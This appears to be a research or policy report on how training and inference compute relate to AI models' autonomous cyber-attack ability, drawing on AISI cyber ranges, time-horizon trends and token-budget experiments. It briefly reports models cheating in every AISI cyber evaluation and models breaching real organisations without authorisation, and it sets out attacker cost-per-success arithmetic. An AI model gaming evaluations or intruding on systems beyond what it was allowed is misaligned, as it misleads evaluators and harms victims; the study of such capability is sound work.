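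OpenAI's models of 2025 did not follow this pattern. GPT-4.5, released in February, scores 137.6, and GPT-5, released in August, scores 150.0. Even GPT-5 nano, the smallest version, scores 141.1. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute to train than GPT-5, although the exact amounts are uncertain. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much compute as the one before.

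Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. They then learned to use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that this gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and get the same results, while still spending about $2 million on post-training.

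OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or to something bigger. But post-training takes a lot of experimentation, which costs more on a larger model, and it needs training tasks that take time to build. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. Chips were another constraint. A GPT-5 that continued the old trend would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of that size would have used at least 200,000 of them.

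The GPT-5 case shows that a better method can outweigh a large difference in compute, not that more pre-training no longer helps. The same was true of other leading models. Epoch estimates that o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of April 2025, used less than three times the training compute of GPT-4 from March 2023, but it scores 147.1 on the index against GPT-4's 126.2. At the Llama 2 rate of 15 points per tenfold increase, tripling the compute would add about 7 points, so about two-thirds of the 21-point gain would have come from other causes, such as better training methods and longer reasoning at run time. This estimate is crude because the rate could be different for stronger models.

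Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, more than any other known model, but it scores 146.9, only a point above GPT-5 mini. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result". Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked improvements in method that other companies had made.

It is hard to tell whether training runs have returned to the old trend since then. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and in You's forecast no pre-training run would reach 10^27 FLOP before 2027. Epoch's 2026 summary still put long-run growth in training compute for leading language models at about fivefold a year, but Grok 4 remained the largest known run. Spending on compute, however, has kept rising. Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though this includes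 the cost of serving customers. The top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model.

### What the final run leaves out

Published compute figures usually refer to the final training run, which produces the released model. Some cover only the pre-training part of that run, which made little difference when post-training took about 1 per cent of the compute. One estimate that Epoch cites is that reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace it would go from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to 100 per cent in eight months. Epoch did not think such growth could continue for much more than a year, because each tripling of post-training compute would soon come close to tripling the whole training budget.

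Synthetic data (training text written by another model) is harder to account for. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters writes a trillion tokens for a smaller model to learn from. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which a count such as the AI Act's would add to the smaller model's total. But the larger model might have taken 10^26 FLOP to train, and the smaller one also benefits from that training. Epoch leaves open whether the count should include the larger model's training compute. Including it would make the total very sensitive to how many models a developer used along the way.

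Developers spend more on the work before a final training run than on the run itself. They test ideas at various scales, generate data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared spending at three companies, using estimates for OpenAI and the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

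| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, with more idle time and failed jobs. The estimates are also uncertain. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 per cent, and perhaps as little as 6.

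Epoch thinks GPT-5 likely used more total compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller. It bases this on OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Which figure matters depends on what a state is trying to do. A state that wants to lead in AI has to pay for experiments, while one that is catching up can learn from published papers, rumours and the behaviour of existing models, so the cost of the final run may be closer to its real cost. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this. MiniMax, which Anthropic says extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share was about the same as OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the matter.

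### Estimating undisclosed compute

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods. If the number of parameters and training tokens is known, analysts can multiply them as in the first section. Epoch prefers this method where the details are available. Otherwise, they can start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

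Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach, typically 30 to 50 per cent in large training runs. For example, OpenAI said that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of work on a V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. At 30 per cent utilisation, this comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The uncertainty is larger for recent models. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Combining the low figures with 30 per cent utilisation gives about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the high figures with 50 per cent give about 7 × 10^26. The true value is unlikely to be at either extreme, since all the inputs would have to be low or high together. Still, an inspector with only this evidence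 could not be sure whether the run had exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

Even a correct count of the chips in one data centre may not be enough to estimate a model's training compute. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for the model, so the company had to train it across several. Analysts will also overestimate the FLOP used in reinforcement learning if they assume normal chip utilisation, because the model spends much of that stage generating text, which uses the chips less efficiently than pre-training does.

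When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits curves to models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that would normally produce the observed scores. This gave an estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch marks as low-precision. The method assumes that the model's developer was about as efficient as the others. It would probably have overestimated GPT-5's compute, since the gains from post-training would have looked like the result of extra compute on curves fitted to older models. These estimates are also useless as evidence that compute predicts capability, because the method assumes that it does, and Epoch advises leaving them out of studies of that relationship.

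Epoch gives its estimates one of three confidence levels, each with a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP therefore has a range of about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. Epoch calls its GPT-4 estimate speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

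The gaps in the data are worst for the models that matter most to security. Epoch compared compute with GPQA and mathematics scores, but left out many of the best models, including OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, because Epoch had no compute estimates for them.

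## How much compute did it take to reach the cyber-attack thresholds?

The best available guess is that reaching the thresholds took around 10^27 FLOP of training compute, but this could be wrong by more than a factor of ten in either direction. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's Astra models became the first to break into a well-secured simulated network without help, but OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train them. The models' abilities are much better documented. Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network and check whether it gains control, which makes cyber operations the best-measured of the security-relevant capabilities.

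### Two simulated networks

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested advanced models since 2023. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The other, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a factory or a power station.

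Both ranges are fairly easy targets. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. "The Last Ones" contains an attack route that the designers planted. No one defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 of the 32 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, eighteen months newer, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps, or 69 per cent. Those steps would take an expert about 6 hours, out of the paper's estimate of 14 hours for the whole attack (AISI later raised the total to 20). Step counts therefore overstate how much of the attack a model has completed, because the later steps take longer.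 On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

The first model to finish "The Last Ones" was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI allowed 100 million tokens in these tests, so the results are not comparable with the 10-million-token ones (the next section covers the effect of token budgets). If the three successful attempts completed all 32 steps, the seven failures averaged about 18, only slightly above Opus 4.6's average.

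AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the improvement from three to six could be partly luck. Finishing Cooling Tower for the first time is stronger evidence that the newer checkpoint was better.

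By the summer, "The Last Ones" was becoming too easy. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, reports that the most capable US models averaged 28.5 of 32 steps. Four closed-weight models had finished the range, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had finished it in 1 of 10.

### Cyber time horizons

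Two ranges are too few to establish a trend. To measure a trend, AISI uses a larger set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and calculates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

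AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that time horizons, measured at a 50 per cent success rate, grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for models since late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth a year. This estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months using software-task results from METR, a research non-profit.

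Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above even the faster trend. If Sonnet 4.5 was on the trend line, a 4.7-month doubling time would have put the time horizon at about 40 minutes by April 2026. Instead, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, and on the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

Those six tasks are also the main weakness of the method. AISI has few human timings for them, and a different six might have been much harder or easier for the models. The longest takes 12 hours, so AISI can't use the tests to distinguish a model with a horizon of 15 hours from one with a horizon of 100. Without the token limit, the success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon at all. Keeping the limit makes the horizons comparable but understates what the models can do.

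Other problems could make the models look more capable than they are. The target systems are undefended, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats gets credit for a skill it may not have, unless the evaluators notice. The trend is good evidence of fast progress, but a poor basis for predicting when a model will be able to break into a particular kind of defended network.

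### A network with no planted route

AISI spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The range has strong access controls and automated protection on its machines, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. AISI didn't plant an attack route, so a model has to find one itself. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

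AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut short one more GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

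According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the newer Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Tests of individual skills show a smaller change than the jump from no successes to nothing but successes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports average success of 100 per cent on isolated network-attack tasks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 per cent. This fits the earlier arithmetic for a 20-step attack. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI also saw the Astra models form and test hypotheses in original security research, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

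Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was barely better than Sol at evading detection, succeeding 52 per cent of the time compared with Sol's 51 per cent. Zero Energy did not test evasion properly, because no security team was watching the network. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks, had no cloud systems, and ran with some standard Windows protections turned off for technical reasons. A set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying "they still had no login credentials". AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit the public versions.

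According to Thesis9, AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate these models Critical, the level that includes carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. But Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Both could be right, because OpenAI does not specify in its definition how well defended a hardened target has to be. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British business networks unaided, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds.

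### What is known about training compute

The table below lists each model's test results and training compute, but the only compute figure is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o.

| Model | Release | AISI result | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 (version tested) | The Last Ones: 1.7 steps on average (10 million tokens) | About 4 × 10^25 FLOP (estimated) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Time horizon of 16 minutes (2.5 million tokens per task) | Not disclosed |
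| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | The Last Ones: 9.8 steps (10 million tokens), 16 steps (100 million) | Not disclosed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | The Last Ones: 3 of 10 attempts; Cooling Tower: none | Not disclosed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Tested by May 2026 | The Last Ones: 6 of 10; Cooling Tower: 3 of 10 | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | The Last Ones: 3 of 10 | Not disclosed |
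| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Zero Energy: none | Not disclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Zero Energy: 11 of 11 completed runs | Not disclosed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Zero Energy: 12 of 12 | Not disclosed |

Training compute for leading models has grown fivefold a year over the long run, according to Epoch AI. Extrapolating at that rate from the first version of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, gives about 9 × 10^26 FLOP by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Rough estimates based on the hardware AI companies own also put the largest pre-training runs of 2026 at around 10^27 FLOP.

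The estimate for GPT-4o is uncertain, and individual models can fall well below the trend, as GPT-5 very likely did. The figure of 10^27 is therefore at best a guess at the scale of the training runs behind these models. The minimum compute needed to produce their skills could be much lower.

Even exact figures for every row would not be enough to determine how much compute an attack capability requires, because the later models also had better training methods, different data and more reinforcement learning. AISI's two doubling times show how misleading a simple fit would be. With compute growing fivefold a year, a doubling time of 8 months implies that ten times more compute makes the time horizon about 4.4 times longer, while a doubling time of 4.7 months implies 12.6 times longer. AISI made these estimates three months apart, and the value of extra compute is unlikely to have changed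 that much in between. Better methods, especially the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024, are a more plausible explanation.

The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview are another example, on a smaller scale. They probably share nearly all of their pre-training, so counting only pre-training would give them about the same FLOP figure, yet only the newer one finished Cooling Tower. Anthropic has not published how much compute it used between the two.

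To measure this more cleanly, a developer would have to train several models by the same method with different amounts of compute and test each on the ranges. That would be expensive, and the smaller models might not get far enough to be informative. The result would also apply only to one method in one year.

There is also no obvious way to tell how much of the compute went into hacking skill. The Frontier Model Forum points out that Mythos and GPT-5.5 are general-purpose models. A developer that wanted only the hacking skill might need less compute, though a model has to understand a lot of ordinary software before it can find flaws in it.

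The top and bottom of the table are more useful to regulators than the gaps in the middle. GPT-4o rarely got past the second step of an attack on an undefended network, yet it probably exceeded the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Models that take over a hardened network also exceed it. OpenAI's own capability thresholds separate models better. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models as High rather than Critical, which puts the dividing line between Sol and Astra, the same place where models go from failing to succeeding on Zero Energy.

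### Evidence from real software

Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets companies look for flaws in their own software before attackers find them. R&D World (2026) reports that the model found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws of high or critical severity across about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the model's rate of false alarms to be lower than human testers'.

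The nearest thing to a comparison between model generations comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6 and 271 in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. That is a twelvefold increase, while the average on "The Last Ones" rose only from 16 steps to 22. This was not a controlled experiment, because the two searches covered different versions of the browser and Mozilla may have worked harder or had better tools the second time. But the first search had presumably removed some of the easier flaws, which would have made the second one harder.

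One objection to the simulated tests does not apply to these findings, since no evaluator had planted the flaws and professional developers had overlooked them. However, the findings cover a narrower skill, because finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and the software's owners were helping. R&D World reports that Mythos also wrote working exploits on its own, but an attacker using one would still have to get past the target's other defences. The total is also hard to interpret without knowing how much code the partners searched and how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

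This kind of work directly benefits defenders, because attackers cannot use a flaw once the owner has fixed it and users have installed the update. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British pilot schemes used leading AI models to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems.

The same article describes AI models breaking into real organisations without authorisation. A combination of OpenAI's models got into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four versions of Claude breached third parties' systems. These incidents are more realistic than any cyber range, but they do not show how often such attacks succeed or how well defended the victims were. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had rated its earlier models below Critical, its highest capability threshold,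 so models can apparently do real damage before they reach that threshold.

Attackers may not need the most advanced abilities. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned in November 2026 that incidents could rise to unprecedented levels. His reason was that AI could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, not that it had invented new ways to attack. AISI's account of original research by the Astra models, published four weeks later, suggests that he may have understated the novelty. Whether AI can invent new attacks matters most to an intelligence service trying to get into one well-guarded network. A criminal group or hostile state that wants to disrupt thousands of poorly protected organisations can do a lot with an older model if it has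 enough computing power to run many copies at once.

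## How does compute spent on running a model change what it can do?

A trained model can do more when it can use more tokens. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The gains are smaller on some other kinds of task, especially those where a model cannot check its own work.

### One long attempt or many short ones

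A user can spend inference compute serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several independent attempts. During a long attempt, the model can explore, see what its commands do and correct its mistakes. Parallel attempts start from scratch, but one of them may find an approach that the others miss.

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

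1 − (1 − p)^k

Mythos Preview first took over "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, ten more attempts would give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. On a real network, a failed attempt could get the attacker locked out for good. If each failure had a 50 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of ever succeeding would be at most 46 per cent, however much compute the attacker had. An attacker who doesn't need to get into a particular network can move on to another one.

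Repeated attempts also require a way to recognise success. Attackers usually have one, since they can see whether they control a machine. METR (2026) cites results for the programming model AlphaCode, whose success rate rose from near zero to over 15 per cent with 1,000 attempts and over 30 per cent with a million. Where no program can check the answers, common ways of choosing among them, such as a majority vote, stop improving the results after several hundred attempts.

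*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together used as many tokens. It averaged the results over six OpenAI and Anthropic models.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |
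| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The last column counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts solved it, so it overstates the results for a user who has no way to pick the right answer. This matters most for the medical questions. On the software and mathematics tasks, splitting the budget across ten attempts beat spending it on one only near the top of the tested range, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts. The researchers did not make this comparison for cyber tasks.

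Splitting a token budget among a few sessions may work better than spending it on one long session or many short ones. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on problems with no known best solution, such as packing shapes tightly. The agents at first improved faster than repeated independent attempts would have, but later more slowly. On one packing puzzle, this change came at 38 million tokens, which suggested splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions. The best of the three beat one long session by a margin equivalent to winning about 82 per cent of comparisons, and ten short sessions by a margin equivalent to winning about 89 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents may slow down because they commit early to an approach and find it increasingly hard to abandon.

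### AISI's token-budget experiments

Evaluators normally cap the tokens or turns in a test to keep it affordable. Until late 2025 the cap made little difference, because most models soon stopped making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular set much higher limits on private sets of cyber tasks, using models from before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Attempts this long do not fit in a model's working memory, so the software periodically replaced earlier work with a summary.

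Recent models improved when given token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved, but by less. AISI could not precisely separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software, and had too few attempts to measure success rates exactly.

In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. The number of tokens doubles 4.6 times over that range, and each doubling adds an average of a little over 5 percentage points. If the pattern continued, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5 after that another 100 million. Extra tokens can therefore take a model across a capability threshold, but each further gain of the same size takes twice as many extra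 tokens as the last.

Results on the two cyber ranges were similar. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59 per cent when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on "The Last Ones" at the smaller budget, and a 59 per cent gain would raise that to about 15.6. The person running the model needs no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

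McFadyen and colleagues later found that some models levelled off on that range. Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level, apparently because it lacked the necessary skills. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview levelled off near the top, where few steps remained. On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

These attempts were cheap. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Some of Irregular's harder tasks approached $100. Irregular suggests judging whether an attack is economical by its cost per success:

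cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

If an attempt costs $10 and works one time in 20, each success costs $200 on average. On hard tasks, AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success first falls as the budget for each attempt grows, because very short attempts rarely succeed. It then rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker could use the same calculation to decide when to give up and start again, though it doesn't include the risk of being noticed.

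### How the budget changes the measured time horizon

A token limit affects some tasks more than others. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens needed for a task rise with the time a skilled human would take, following a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^β, with β between about 0.7 and 1.0

AISI modelled the number of tokens an AI needs for a task as proportional to the time the task takes a person, raised to the power β. If β is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens. If β is 0.7, it needs about five times as many. AISI fitted this relationship to 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. It used the fewest tokens with which any model had solved each task, so the relationship is not just a result of models wasting tokens on long tasks.

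AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. These round figures rise faster than the formula predicts, since even with β at 1, a 40-hour week would need only 40 times as many tokens as an hour. The fit may underestimate how many tokens long tasks need, because it includes only tasks that some model solved within its limit. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-examined 228 software tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

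Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones", a task that takes an expert 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the test had been capped at 10 million, every model would have appeared incapable of the task.

AISI's estimates of the cyber time horizon depend heavily on the cap on tokens per task. With a cap of 2.5 million, the limit used for the 4.7-month doubling time in the previous section, the best models have a horizon of roughly 2 hours. With 50 million, it is about 14 hours. For one recent model, raising the cap increased the horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

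The larger budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. Applied to AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, that increase would mean doubling about every 2.9 months, though this is a rough conversion because AISI's figure covers a longer period.

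The 14-hour figure is approximate because it is longer than any of AISI's tasks. Tokens are also not the only constraint. If they were, under the power law a 20-fold larger budget would have lengthened the horizon at least 20-fold, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. Some of the shortfall may come from a lack of longer tasks to test. Models probably also fail some long tasks for reasons that more tokens don't fix.

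### Where more tokens help less

Scores on HealthBench showed the clearest plateau, rising by only 0.3 points when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from the usual 16,000 tokens to 10 million. A model answering a medical question in text has nothing to run or test, so it has few ways to use the extra tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers added 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9 when they were not.

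AISI reports that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25 per cent. But evaluators already use large budgets for these tests, and McFadyen and colleagues found little improvement beyond them. Performance rose by 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro when the budget went from 16 million to 30 million tokens, and by 1.3 points on TerminalBench when it went from 7.3 million to 10 million. The TerminalBench result is weaker evidence of a plateau, because the budget grew by only about 37 per cent and all six models were still improving.

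METR's results are the main reason to doubt that the cyber findings apply beyond cybersecurity. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord describes a chart of time horizon against spending that METR published with its GPT-5 results. Each AI model's time horizon eventually stops growing as spending rises, whereas people cost about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task.

In July, METR (2026) reported on agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem that volunteers had worked on for two years. METR spent more than $10,000 on the agents and estimated that humans became the better value at a spending level between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. Two older models made no real progress. But most of the money went on experiments rather than tokens, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out newer models such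 as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

Other software results are more favourable. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr, who works with METR, recalls that single attempts at a set of machine-learning research tasks usually levelled off, as expected, but the best result kept improving as the number of attempts grew. The models could see their scores as they worked, which made it easy to keep the best attempt.

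Models can also work on some projects for a very long time. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, models must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same work would take an unaided engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Another attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. The models may have seen some of the original code during training, although they also rebuilt programs they showed no sign of having memorised.

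Together, these results suggest that extra tokens help most when a model gets quick and reliable feedback. Breaking into a network provides a lot of this feedback, such as whether a password works. Cyber-attack therefore benefits unusually strongly from more inference compute, so its results are a poor guide to tasks such as assessing an adversary's intentions, where the answer may not become clear for years.

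### What one attempt costs in FLOP

The model from the first section has 100 billion active parameters, so it needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. An attempt of 100 million tokens, AISI's limit on "The Last Ones", takes:

2 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP

An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. It would complete the attempt in 50,000 seconds, or roughly 14 hours.

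Training this model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as 450,000 such attempts. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 26 days for the training run at the same efficiency. The cluster could then make 10,000 attempts every 14 hours.

Stored text is probably the biggest of several things this example leaves out. An agent rereads its instructions and earlier work before each new action, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) cites research finding that input accounts for most of the cost of such tasks. Software can store the results of earlier calculations instead of repeating them, but evaluators often still count the reread tokens. In one of Liu and colleagues' sessions, the model had to process only about 3 million of 100 million tokens afresh. At that proportion, the attempt above would take 6 × 10^17 FLOP, or 25 minutes of chip time, plus the work of comparing new tokens with the stored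 ones.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up at least 200 gigabytes of memory. An H100 holds 80, so the model needs three or more chips, and the 14 hours are chip-hours. Chips also often run well below 40 per cent of their peak speed when generating text. Epoch AI introduced an index in November 2026 that compares chips for inference by their memory and connections as well as their FLOP/s. A user can't keep speeding up a long attempt by adding chips, because the model has to finish one action before it can choose the next, but they can add chips to run more attempts in parallel.

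Developers do not publish how many active parameters their leading models have, and a model five times as large would need five times the compute. Even so, a group with a copy of the weights could make such an attempt on a few rented or stolen chips.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

If extra inference makes a model more capable, a smaller model run for longer can sometimes match a larger one. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) made the first broad estimates of this tradeoff, before developers introduced reasoning models, using evidence from language models, programming and board games.

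| Type of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with a chain of reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings only in programming and formal mathematics. Many cyber tasks look similar because software can check the result, but failed attempts on a defended network carry risks for the attacker.

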